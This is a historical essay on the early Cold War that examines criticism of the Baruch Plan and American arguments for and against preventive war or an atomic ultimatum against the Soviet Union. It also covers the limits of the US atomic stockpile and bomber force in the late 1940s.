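Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice president, made the best-known criticism from inside the American government. On 23 July 1946 he sent Truman a long private letter about policy towards the Soviet Union, and the letter became public in September. Wallace thought the plan asked other countries to stop military atomic research and reveal their uranium and thorium while the United States kept its technical knowledge until it was satisfied with the controls. He thought the Soviet Union's main bargaining advantages were that Americans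 did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had, and that the plan would take these advantages away early. He did not think Americans would have accepted such terms if the Soviet Union had been the country with the bomb.

Wallace wanted the two governments to agree in advance on a definite sequence of steps, and he thought the argument over the veto was largely irrelevant. Baruch replied that Wallace had misunderstood the plan, because a treaty would fix the stages and the United States could not decide for itself whether to move to the next one. The two men met, but Wallace never signed the correction Baruch wanted. By then Truman had dismissed Wallace from the Cabinet after a public speech on foreign policy.

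Baruch described his offer correctly. His June speech called for the treaty either to fix the stages or to set out how to move between them, so Wallace was wrong to suggest in his letter that the United States could simply wait until it felt satisfied. But Wallace was right that the Soviet Union would have to give up important information early, and the August meeting shows that the last American steps were still uncertain. Ridgway's requirement that every country prove its good faith was close to what Wallace feared, although Hancock said that the United States could not judge this alone.

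The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had advised his government on military science, developed a fuller criticism in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948). He argued that inspection would disadvantage the Soviet Union more than the United States. American territory was already fairly open, but Soviet territory was hard for Western planners to map, and foreign inspectors would reveal possible targets while the Americans still had atomic bombs.

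Blackett also thought the plan might hold back the Soviet economy. He expected atomic power to matter more to a country that was still industrialising than to the United States, which already had plenty of energy. An international authority with a Western majority would decide where to put the large plants, and could keep Soviet output low in the name of strategic balance. The August meeting makes this worry look reasonable. Eberstadt did not want the Authority to have unlimited power to choose locations and suggested that the Military Staff Committee might have to approve them. Hancock raised the possibility of quotas on raw materials. No one at the meeting proposed to deprive the Soviet Union of atomic power, but they were treating location and supply as military questions.

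The physicist I. I. Rabi replied in the *Atlantic Monthly* that Blackett had played down the bomb's importance. Blackett thought the atomic bombs of that time could not decide a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. This view was hard to reconcile with his explanation of why the Soviet Union had so much to fear from revealing its targets, though an attack can do terrible damage without winning a war. The sociologist Edward Shils went further and treated Blackett's book as an apology for the Soviet position.

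Blackett's objection to inspection would have applied to any reliable ban, since inspectors would have had to travel around the Soviet Union whoever owned the mines and whatever happened to the veto. If Moscow could not accept such inspection while the Americans had bombs, and the Americans would not give up their bombs without it, better wording would not have produced an agreement. The objection about atomic power was easier to meet, since a treaty could have guaranteed each country a minimum supply. Blackett made a good case that a government with no plans for aggression could have had serious reasons to reject the Baruch Plan, but he did not show that Gromyko's alternative would have been safe.

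### Punishment and the step to an ultimatum

American officials discussed using atomic weapons to enforce the treaty, although Baruch did not say that the United States would bomb a country that broke it. In April, Hancock had been thinking about an attack with atomic bombs. At the August meeting, Turner said that countries would need to respond very quickly to a violation and could do so more effectively if bombs still existed. Kenney's plan for an American stockpile would have made its bombs available to the United Nations. Acheson therefore had good reason to fear that Moscow would associate the penalties with an American threat of war.

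The Baruch Plan's penalties applied to countries that joined the agreement and then violated it, not to countries that refused to join. Russell's ultimatum, and the one Eliot built around the plan, would have extended the threat to countries that refused. Threatening those countries with war needs a separate justification, because only a government that signs a treaty can be said to have accepted its penalties.

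Advocates of an ultimatum drew much of their justification from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. The United States had offered to give up its monopoly, most of the Commission had approved, and the Soviet Union had preferred to remain free to build a bomb. Western governments could also present an ultimatum as the will of the United Nations majority instead of an American attempt to dominate the world.

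The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan was weak evidence that the Soviet Union intended to attack anyone. An aggressive government would probably have refused the plan, but a frightened one might have refused it too. Suppose someone thought there was an even chance that the Soviet government was aggressive, and that an aggressive government was certain to refuse. If a defensive government had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the refusal should have raised that estimate only to about 53 per cent. If a defensive government had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, it should have raised the estimate to about 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that rejection was weaker evidence of aggression if the terms were hard for a peaceful Soviet government to accept. The terms therefore mattered to the argument for an ultimatum.

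Russell eventually accepted part of this criticism. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he still praised the Baruch Plan as generous for a country with an atomic monopoly. But he now thought it unsurprising that Stalin's government found some of the plan's features unacceptable, since it had reason to distrust the Western powers and knew they could nearly always outvote it at the United Nations.

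## The case against preventive war and its official rejection

The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan could not show that war was coming if a frightened government might have refused it as readily as an aggressive one. Advocates of an early attack needed to show both that war was coming and that fighting now would go much better than fighting later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of first strikes written for the US Air Force, uses much the same two tests and adds that political damage can outweigh even a considerable military advantage. Opponents of preventive war criticized the argument on all three grounds. George Kennan, one of the earliest, accepted that the Soviet Union was hostile but did not think it wanted a war with a strong and united West.

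### Kennan on patience and prestige

Kennan set out this view in the Long Telegram and then in "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which *Foreign Affairs* published in July 1947 under the pseudonym X. He thought the Soviet leaders regarded the capitalist world as an enemy and would press forward wherever nobody resisted them. But their doctrine taught them that capitalism would eventually destroy itself, so they had no deadline and no reason to gamble what they had already won. They could retreat before a stronger opponent and try again elsewhere. Kennan therefore rejected the comparison with Hitler that Russell and many others relied on.

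Kennan warned in the 1947 article that threats and bluster might put Soviet leaders in a position where they could not yield, even if they saw that yielding was sensible. He wanted Western governments to stay calm and make demands that Moscow could meet without much loss of prestige. An ultimatum on atomic control would have been nearly the opposite, because a hostile alliance would have publicly ordered the Soviet government to admit foreign inspectors or be bombed. If Kennan was right about prestige, the public commitment that Lackey thought necessary to make the threat believable would also have made it harder for Stalin to comply.

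Kennan's argument therefore lowers two of the estimates that the case for a threat depended on, the chance of a later war and the chance that Moscow would give way. With the invented figures used earlier, waiting is worth 72 if the chance of a later war is 20 per cent. A threat is then better only if the chance that Moscow would give way is above about 53 per cent.

Kennan also thought that time favoured the West. The Soviet Union had an exhausted population, an uneven economy and no settled way of passing power from one leader to the next. He expected that if the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, the strain would eventually lead to the break-up or gradual mellowing of the system. He compared the two societies as a whole and judged the Soviet position weaker, while advocates of preventive war focused on the American lead in atomic weapons, which was certain to shrink.

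Kennan's case was weakest on the Soviet bomb, about which he wrote very little in either text. Russell or von Neumann could have replied that Soviet leaders were cautious because they were weak, and would be bolder once they had atomic weapons. This reply has some support, because in 1950, less than a year after the Soviet test, Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. But he kept Soviet ground troops out of the fighting, which is closer to what Kennan would have predicted than to what Russell feared. Kennan was right about how the Soviet system would end, though it took more than forty years.

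### Brodie on what the bomb was for

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a book of essays he wrote with four colleagues at Yale, Bernard Brodie asked how countries could live with atomic bombs if nobody managed to abolish them, a question Kennan had left aside. He saw no prospect of a defence stopping enough bombers to save a country's cities. He also thought that having the larger stockpile would no longer matter once each side had enough bombs to ruin the other. Advocates of preventive war used this point as a reason for haste.

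Brodie concluded instead that a government expecting to lose its own cities in return would gain nothing by destroying another country's, even if it won the war. He therefore argued that the first task of American security policy was to make sure the country could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The military establishment had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

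If Brodie was right, a Soviet bomb would be dangerous but would not make war likely, and the United States could respond by protecting its bombers instead of destroying Soviet laboratories. But his argument applied to the period after the American monopoly ended. It gave the United States no selfish reason to hold back in 1946, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs. It also required both sides to keep forces that could survive an attack and to avoid starting a war by accident or miscalculation, and nobody could guarantee either condition. An advocate of preventive war who accepted Brodie's logic could still argue that an immediate, one-sided war was safer than trusting two governments to meet those conditions for decades.

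American officers did not adopt Brodie's view quickly. The historian Russell Weigley thought that deterrence became American military policy soon after August 1945, but Gentile finds that the war plans do not support this. Many officers expected the Soviet Union to open any war with a surprise air attack on American cities. Gentile points out that this fear could justify either keeping forces ready to respond, as Brodie wanted, or striking first.

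### NSC 68

By 1950 official Washington took a darker view of the Soviet Union than Kennan did. Paul Nitze, who had replaced him as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, was the main author of the National Security Council paper NSC 68. It described a Soviet drive for world domination and called for a rapid military build-up. That view gave strong reason to take preventive war seriously, but NSC 68 rejected it, which is good evidence that an official could share most of Russell's fears about Moscow without accepting his remedy.

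Nitze and his colleagues began with the arguments for war. Some supporters held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back from open attack only because that suited it. Others added that democracies would mobilise enough to stop Soviet expansion only in an actual war. The drafters found this second argument powerful in the light of history, but thought the objections to war so strong that the West would have to prove the argument wrong.

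NSC 68, the National Security Council paper, first questions whether an attack would succeed. It says the United States has enough atomic force "to open the road to victory in a long war", but does not expect atomic bombing alone to make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet armies could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. The Americans would then have to fight a long war in which Western Europe lost its free institutions and much of its ability to recover. Russell had accepted similar losses in his letter to Marseille, but NSC 68 counts them as a reason against the war.

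NSC 68 then gave reasons against preventive war that would apply even if the attack went well. Americans would probably support the war once it started, but knowing that their own country had struck without warning would be "morally corrosive". A large number of them would question whether the war was just and whether their government had honestly tried everything else. NSC 68 predicted that these doubts would be more widespread abroad, especially in Western Europe, where Soviet occupiers would have killed the people best able to argue for the West. Allies who blamed America for the disaster would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Victory would also bring the United States little closer to winning the conflict of ideas, which NSC 68 considered the fundamental one.

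The moral argument in NSC 68 is largely a prediction about how people would react. The paper says that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that the experience would damage the country, but it does not say that Soviet civilians had a right not to be bombed in peacetime. Elsewhere, it says that practical and ideological considerations both pointed towards changing the world "by means short of war". NSC 68 seems to assume that a free society that launched such an attack would harm what it was trying to defend, so it had little need to separate principle from interest.

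NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but allowed the United States to attack pre-emptively if a Soviet blow was on its way or about to fall. It held that modern weapons made landing the first blow increasingly valuable.

Nitze wanted a build-up, and NSC 68 set out four courses before recommending that one, so it was likely to dwell on the faults of the other three, including war. But he could have dismissed war in a sentence, and he had no public to impress because the paper was top secret. Truman approved its conclusions at the end of September 1950.

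### Truman's broadcast and the allies

Truman had already publicly rejected preventive war on 1 September, a week after Matthews had called for a war to compel cooperation and as the air force was removing Anderson. His speech was mainly about Korea (Truman Library, 1950). Truman listed eight things that Americans believed or wanted, and the seventh was that "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." He called such a war the weapon of dictators and said the United States was arming only to defend itself against aggression.

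Truman, like Russell, drew on the history of the 1930s, which he said taught that appeasing dictators led to world war. But he took this as a reason to resist the invasion of South Korea and to increase the armed forces from about one and a half million to nearly three million. He said that strong, determined and united free nations could discourage the Soviet leaders from new aggression. A government could accept the lesson of Munich and resist an attack when it came without concluding that it should attack first.

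In the broadcast, Truman's argument against preventive war was about what kind of country the United States was. He gave no military reason and did not discuss what would follow a victory over the Soviet Union. His argument would not have persuaded Orvil Anderson, whose definition of aggression made an early attack count as defence.

The rest of the speech suggests that Truman also wanted to reassure governments sending soldiers to fight under an American commander that the United States was not planning to turn the Korean War into an attack on the Soviet Union. He told the Chinese people that he hoped they would stay out of Korea, and said that he did not want Formosa or a general war. He announced that thirty members of the United Nations had pledged concrete aid, including a Greek offer of troops that had reached him just before he went on air. That December, Attlee flew to Washington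 after Truman told reporters that the government was actively considering using the atomic bomb in Korea.

The allies had some power to enforce their objections. According to Gentile, the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union relied on advance bases in Britain, Egypt and India. To start a war from those bases, a president would have had to get the host governments' consent or deceive them. The Soviet army would have struck back in Western Europe.

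In his memoirs Truman recalled that many in the military had advocated preventive war, and replied that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks Truman was reading the later policy of deterrence back into the years before 1950. This is a fair criticism of how Truman described American strategy, but it casts less doubt on his account of his own opinion. The Joint Chiefs officially invited him to change the policy when they sent him the Crossroads board's proposal on aggression, but preventive war never became policy.

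### Eisenhower's change of mind

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, came closer than Truman to seriously considering preventive war. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion, he wrote a private memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. He reasoned that leaders who understood what these weapons could do and still made no honest effort at international control must be presumed to be considering their aggressive use. The United States would therefore always have to be ready to do more damage than it suffered. If this continued indefinitely, he thought, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose.

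Eisenhower's first step has the same weakness as the argument from the failure of the Baruch Plan, but the rest of his reasoning was new. Russell and von Neumann feared a later war, while Eisenhower feared that even a successful peace might destroy American freedom if the country had to stay armed forever. Persuading him that the Soviet Union would never attack would not have fully answered this worry, because the burden of staying armed would remain for as long as Americans believed it was necessary.

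Later that month he raised the same worry with the National Security Council, which was discussing how to defend North America against atomic attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 163d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower asked about a test in Seattle in which a new B-52 bomber had hopelessly outdistanced an American fighter, and he doubted that fighters could stop bombers that flew so fast and so high. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, warned that the country could never have a perfect defence. The officials also debated whether to offer half a million or a million dollars for information about atomic material smuggled into the country.

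Eisenhower said the council had been avoiding a dilemma. It had found no way to meet the Soviet threat without ever greater controls on the economy and on people's freedom, and the result might be a "garrison state". As a remedy, he suggested a minimum military establishment that could expand quickly in an emergency, at a cost the country could bear for a long time. In October he approved a strategy that relied more on nuclear retaliation because it was cheaper than large conventional forces. If the United States could afford to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the reason he had given Dulles for considering war no longer held.

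The idea returned in the spring of 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. "The Origins of Overkill", a 1983 article by David Alan Rosenberg, describes the episode. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army Chief of Staff, objected strongly on moral grounds in a paper that was not meant for the public.

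On 11 August 1954 a reporter asked Eisenhower about suggestions "by people in high places" that the country should start a preventive war. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, said he had first heard the term in the early days of Hitler. He thought that, if it meant anything, it meant a quick police action to avoid a much greater disaster later. He said atomic and hydrogen weapons had made that impossible, because the war itself would be a disaster, leaving several cities in ruins without transport or sanitation. "That isn't preventive war; that is war", he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

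Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* noticed that Eisenhower had given only military reasons and asked whether he had others. Eisenhower told a story about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that the church had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but saw no point in going through them when preventive war was already unthinkable "in today's conditions".

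The qualification matters because this kind of reason applies only when the other side can hit back or the war would be terrible for some other reason. Such a reason would not have settled the question in 1946. Eisenhower also told another reporter that it would be wrong to ignore the hydrogen bomb's influence, especially on people who felt "even more exposed than do we". He was presumably thinking of the British and other Europeans, whom Soviet bombers could reach much more easily.

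In January 1955 Eisenhower approved NSC 5501, a statement of basic national security policy that directed the United States and its allies to reject both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war. Without the ban on provocation, someone who thought Americans would never strike first could still have proposed goading the Soviet Union into doing so, and the study group had come close to suggesting this.

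Eisenhower kept the option of using atomic weapons first. A White House memorandum of 8 December 1954, a month before he approved NSC 5501, summarised his views on the defence of Europe (White House, 1954). He held that if American forces were to stay there, the United States must be free to decide on its own to use atomic weapons when those forces were threatened. A threat to American troops is a much narrower ground for war than a Soviet research programme, but it could arise before any Soviet attack.

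### Governing a defeated Soviet Union

Two months before the press conference, Eisenhower had raised a different objection with senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, according to the diary of his press secretary, James Hagerty. He asked them to suppose that the United States could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and the other centres of Soviet power within a day, and then asked what they would do with such a victory. They would face a starving territory from the Elbe to the Pacific, he said, with no government or communications. Eisenhower knew what it took to feed and administer even part of a ruined country because he had been military governor of the American zone of Germany in 1945.

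Kennan's staff at the State Department had reached a similar view in August 1948, when the Soviet Union still had no bomb. NSC 20/1 assumed that the United States could not occupy and administer all of the Soviet Union after a war, because the country was too large and populous and its peoples too foreign to American administrators. The staff expected that the United States would have to deal with whatever Russian authority survived, which might not be democratic or friendly.

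Bombing could destroy the Soviet plants, but some of the scientists would survive, along with the uranium in the ground and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. A new government that had just lost its cities to American atomic weapons would have had a strong motive to build its own. To end the atomic danger for good, the Americans would have had to inspect the country for decades, with troops to protect the inspectors, or bomb it again whenever it began to recover. Wilson told the National Security Council in September 1953 that keeping about three million men in uniform was already all the country could manage, according to minutes the State Department later published. An occupation on this scale would have needed many of those men, and probably the kind of controls at home that had made Eisenhower wonder about war.

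Advocates had possible answers. Burnham had hoped to divide the Soviet people from their rulers, and Russell imagined a world authority taking over once the war was won. The Americans had also governed Japan after burning most of its cities, and by 1950 it was becoming an ally. But Japan had surrendered with its emperor and civil service in place. A war that began by destroying the Soviet government might have left nobody able to surrender for the country.

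### Which reasons carried weight

Officials gave different reasons in different places, and the table separates what they said in confidence from what they told the public.

| Reason | In secret papers and private meetings | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | NSC 68: a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and corrosive; Ridgway's objection in 1954 | Truman's main argument in 1950; Eisenhower mentioned it only when pressed |
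| Military | NSC 68: bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender | Eisenhower's main argument in 1954: nuclear war would ruin whatever it was meant to save |
| Allied | NSC 68: Western Europe would suffer most and would blame America | Truman stressed the unity of the free nations without linking it to preventive war |
| Post-war | NSC 20/1, NSC 68 and Eisenhower's question at Quantico | Absent from Truman's broadcast and from Eisenhower's answer in August 1954 |

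Leaders made moral arguments in private as well as in public. Truman made one in his broadcast, but Eisenhower's public answer was almost entirely practical. His most openly moral language, about a duty to future generations, appears in a private memorandum, where it counted in favour of starting a war. NSC 68, which was not written for the public, also gives moral reasons and states that they ruled out an attack, even though nobody could measure them.

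It is still hard to say whether moral reasons alone would have been enough to rule out preventive war, because American leaders never refused one on principle while believing it would be decisive and could be won at little loss. During the atomic monopoly, the United States lacked the strength to protect Western Europe, so there were military as well as moral arguments against war. By 1953 the American arsenal was much larger and the doubts NSC 68 had expressed about a long war were weaker, but the danger of retaliation had begun to replace them.

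Eisenhower's general attitude to nuclear war is a reason for some caution about his moral objections to preventive war. History News Network quotes him telling the British ambassador, in his second term, that "he would rather be atomized than communized". He was willing to accept enormous destruction if the Soviet Union started a war, so he cannot have objected to nuclear weapons as such. He may have felt a real difference between defending a country, however great the destruction, and choosing when to start a war, but the press conference gives little evidence of it.

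Moral opinion most clearly affected what people were prepared to propose, as the attempts to redefine aggression suggest. Gentile argues that preventive war failed to become policy partly because of the American ideal of never striking the first blow, and partly because it was unclear what would justify a war. Nobody could say whether Soviet speeches predicting the end of capitalism were enough, or mere possession of a bomb. The military and allied reasons probably did more to keep presidents from reopening the question. The post-war problem deserved more attention than it got, since it would have remained even if every bomber had reached its target.

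### How long the idea lasted

Trachtenberg and Rosenberg both describe the idea of preventive war as lasting beyond 1950, although the official statements suggest that Truman ended it that year and Eisenhower merely confirmed the decision. In Trachtenberg's account, American leaders were cautious early in the Korean War because they felt dangerously unprepared, and became more willing to risk escalation once the build-up had restored their advantage by 1953. Rosenberg's account of the 1954 study group shows that officers were still presenting a deliberate war as an option nearly four years after Truman had called it a weapon of dictators.

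Buhite and Hamel's end date of 1955 fits this evidence better than 1950 does. But Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles is easy to overread. He raised the question of preventive war only in case the cost of deterrence became unbearable, and he spent the next months trying to make sure that it did not. A president set on war would have had less reason to worry about what the country could afford over the long term. The memorandum shows that he still thought the idea worth considering in private in 1953, but by August 1954 he was telling reporters that he would not even hear it proposed.

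## Whether a threat or an attack could have worked

Eisenhower commanded a large atomic force by the time he wondered whether the United States should start a war at the best moment it could choose. Truman had no such force for most of the American atomic monopoly. People who wanted an ultimatum or an attack in those years often assumed that the only country with atomic bombs must have plenty of them, and official secrecy kept them from finding out. Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that someone present recalled he "looked grim and gray".

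### Bombs, bombers and crews

In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium cores for its bombs, and Groves was struggling to keep the plants that could make more. For a time it seemed that technical trouble would partly close Hanford, which produced the plutonium. The table compares the stock with what military planners wanted. The figures up to 1949 are estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited in Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. The 1950 figures come from Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988).

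| Year | Bombs in stock | What planners wanted or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | No joint plan yet |
| 1946 | 9 | First joint plan: 196 bombs on 20 cities |
| 1947 | 13 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities, repeated if necessary |
| 1948 | 50 | Halfmoon: an atomic offensive starting about 15 days after a Soviet attack |
| 1949 | 170 | Trojan: 133 bombs on 70 cities |
| June 1950 | Nearly 300 | About three months of bombing to subdue Moscow |

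The planners of 1946 asked for more than twenty times as many bombs as the country had. They had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed that a large number would be ready, according to *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). The officers who planned Broiler also overestimated the stockpile. They counted on at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were still only about 50, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student essay on the atomic monopoly. The stockpile did not pass Trojan's requirement until 1949, the year of the Soviet test, and it was still well short of the 400 bombs that *American Diplomacy* gives as the estimated number needed to defeat the Soviet Union.

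The air force would also have had trouble delivering the bombs it had. From 1946 to the middle of 1948, only about thirty to thirty-five B-29s could carry an atomic bomb, all in a single group at Roswell, New Mexico. Battle puts the number at twenty-two for 1947. These aircraft could not reach Soviet targets from the United States, so they would have had to move to bases abroad. Air force leaders quietly acknowledged that even from there, crews would have to fly one-way missions to reach some of Broiler's targets.

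In 1948 a crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day. Trojan called for 25 bombs in the first strike, on the ninth day of the war. At the 1948 rate, the crews would have had only 18 ready by then. The shortfall would have been less serious for a surprise attack, because the crews could have started work before the war.

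Soon after Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit the target. Over 303 bombing runs, the circular error probable (the distance from the target within which half the bombs would land) was 10,100 feet. Officers assessing Trojan a few months later assumed 3,000 feet. If a bomb wrecked everything within about 6,000 feet, roughly the radius of destruction at Hiroshima, and misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, a crew would have had about a 94 per cent chance of wrecking its target factory with the assumed error, but only 22 per cent with the error in LeMay's exercise. Poor aim would have reduced the military value of an attack more than the number of deaths, because a bomb that missed a factory in a large city by two miles could still have killed thousands of people.

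Crews also needed to know where their targets were. By 1947 the air force had listed about 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but Battle writes that many were no longer worth attacking or impossible to locate. Much of the information came from interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet Union, and the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Chief of Naval Operations, doubted in 1948 that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and hit "targets whose locations are not accurately known". The navy was competing with the air force for money, so Denfeld had a motive to play down the bombers' chances, but LeMay's exercise suggests his doubts were justified.

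### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the air force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) covers the first phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack seventy target areas in about thirty days. The officers assumed that all the bombs would reach their targets, because the Joint Chiefs were having the chances of delivery examined separately.

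Even with this generous assumption, Harmon and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union would lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity and could repair some of the damage. The bombers would probably destroy about three-quarters of Soviet oil refining, all production of high-octane aviation fuel and 45 per cent of steelmaking, but hardly any electricity generation. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties, in cities with a total population of 28 million. If only half the bombs arrived, they expected about 1.5 million deaths. They warned that their calculations looked more precise than the evidence justified.

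The committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. For most Soviet people, it would confirm official propaganda about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. A minority might hope that the war would free them from oppression, but they would have little effect unless conditions became much more favourable. The committee also noted that Germany had maintained and even increased its output of essential war materials under Allied bombing until 1944, although the committee did not expect Soviet industry to recover as efficiently.

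Japan's surrender after two atomic bombs gave some support to the case for an attack, but by August 1945 Japan had already lost its navy and most of its merchant fleet, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The Joint Chiefs accepted the committee's conclusions in general, but described those about morale as informed opinions on a controversial subject. Nobody could know how the Soviet people would react, so the forecast that they would not surrender was less certain than the estimates of damage to refineries.

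Harmon and colleagues thought that the bomb was the only way to do serious damage quickly and that using it early would greatly reduce casualties in the rest of the war. But they were describing the opening of a long war that the Allies would also have to fight on land and at sea, as they had fought Germany.

The plan set some bombs aside for Soviet atomic installations, but the committee found that the Americans did not have enough confirmed knowledge to assign any of them to a target. The committee also had no evidence that the attacks on the seventy cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme. These findings did the most damage to the case for preventive war, because an attack in May 1949, less than four months before the Soviet test, could have killed millions of people without stopping the Soviet bomb.

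The committee was assessing the American response to a Soviet attack. An American surprise attack might have gone better in some ways, because more Soviet aircraft would have been on the ground and the Soviet army would not yet have been moving west. But the bomber crews still would not have known where to find the atomic plants, and Soviet citizens would probably have been even angrier if the Americans had started the war.

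### Western Europe as a hostage

Soviet bombers could do little harm to the United States in the late 1940s, but the Soviet army could invade France. Harmon and colleagues thought the atomic offensive would not seriously reduce that army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe or the Middle East. Damage to refineries would later leave Soviet forces short of fuel, but they would use the most supplies in about the first ninety days and probably had enough stored for their early operations. The shortage might therefore have come too late to keep them out of Paris.

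By American and British estimates, the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, thirty or more of them already in Eastern Europe. In March 1949 the Western countries could field about ten divisions and some brigades against them. NSC 20/4, a policy paper Truman approved in November 1948, estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other estimates were two months. American planners expected to withdraw at first, bomb the Soviet Union from Britain and other bases, and mobilise an army to return to the continent.

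These figures probably made the Soviet army look stronger than it was. Many of its divisions were below full strength, and American intelligence thought a Soviet rifle division had half the combat power of an American infantry division. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Western governments exaggerated the threat. Ojserkis concludes in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that the Truman administration may have overstated Soviet superiority on the ground, but that the superiority was real. Avey also thinks any exaggeration was too small to change the basic balance of forces. Even if each Soviet division counted as half an American one, the thirty or so in Eastern Europe would have outnumbered the Western forces, and more could have followed.

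Despite the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack by occupying the Western European countries the Americans were trying to protect. The Americans would then have had to bomb Soviet forces and captured factories on allied soil, as Bertrand Russell expected in his letter to Walter Marseille. An ultimatum had the same weakness, because American bombers needed bases from the governments most exposed to Soviet retaliation.

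### When Americans expected the Soviet bomb

Estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb ranged from Wedemeyer's few years, which proved right, to Groves's twenty. Bushwacker, a 1948 war plan, assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb in 1952. According to Battle, NSC 20/4 estimated that Soviet forces would have full atomic, biological and chemical capabilities by 1955. The Soviet test of August 1949 did not prove that estimate wrong, because it was a forecast of a usable arsenal.

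Long estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb weakened the case for haste. Anyone who believed Groves's estimate had no reason to start a war in 1947, and even someone who accepted Bushwacker's assumption would have thought several years remained. Knowing the true date would have given believers in the wasting-asset argument more reason to hurry, but the United States would then have had to fight with nine bombs in 1946 or fifty in 1948.

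The error also affected the case for delay, including the advice that Russell heard from strategists in 1948. They were right that the West would become stronger. The American stock grew about sixfold in the two years after June 1948, but by the end of that period the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. The American atomic force was weak until the monopoly was ending or over, so at no time in these years did the United States have both the strength and the monopoly that the argument for attack needed.

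Poor intelligence would also have made the Soviet atomic programme hard to bomb. Officials underestimated its progress by three years or more, so they were unlikely to have a good list of its laboratories and plants, and the Harmon report confirms that they did not have one.

### The Berlin blockade

An ultimatum might have succeeded without bombing if it had frightened the Soviet leaders enough. The nearest test came in June 1948, when the United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state and introduced a new currency in their zones. Soviet leaders feared that a recovering Germany would join a bloc against them. They stopped road traffic to the Western sectors of Berlin on 19 June, and rail and river traffic five days later. They hoped to make the Western governments negotiate about Germany as a whole or leave the city. The West supplied its sectors by air, and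 the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

In the Berlin blockade, the Soviet Union challenged the United States over something it considered vital, despite the American atomic monopoly. Stalin could have waited until he had his own bomb, but he thought the creation of a West German state was too dangerous to leave unanswered.

On 15 July the American government announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. The press described the flight as a training mission, but many people saw it as a show of resolve. The aircraft were similar to those that had bombed Japan, but none could carry atomic bombs, and the government sent no bombs with them. Avey thinks the Soviet leaders probably knew this. He adds that they learned nothing new from the deployment, since they already expected the Americans to use atomic weapons in a war. The Soviet leadership had approved new air defences,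 mainly for Moscow, on 30 June, before the B-29s arrived.

American officials did not think at the time that the B-29s had done much to settle the Berlin crisis. Dingman shows that they became more confident later that the bombers had helped, as they forgot the details, and that they took this supposed lesson into the Korean War. Truman had been careful in 1948. He refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs, and his diplomats tried to leave Moscow a way to back down without humiliation.

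Soviet behaviour during the Berlin blockade is better evidence of fear. Soviet fighters did not seriously interfere with the airlift, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes. Jamming Western radar would have made the flights much harder without anyone firing a shot, but the Soviets did not do it. They also allowed a good deal of trade between the Western sectors and the surrounding zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

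Moscow had also given way in some earlier disputes. In August 1945 Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, and the Soviet military then forbade its ships and aircraft to go towards Hokkaido. Soviet troops left Iran in the spring of 1946, and later that year Moscow dropped its demand for a role in controlling the Turkish Straits. Avey argues that the American atomic monopoly helped cause this restraint. He quotes Gromyko's recollection that the Soviet General Staff "had their heads in their hands" when they heard about the bomb, and that they considered what ten or fifteen such bombs could do to Soviet cities.

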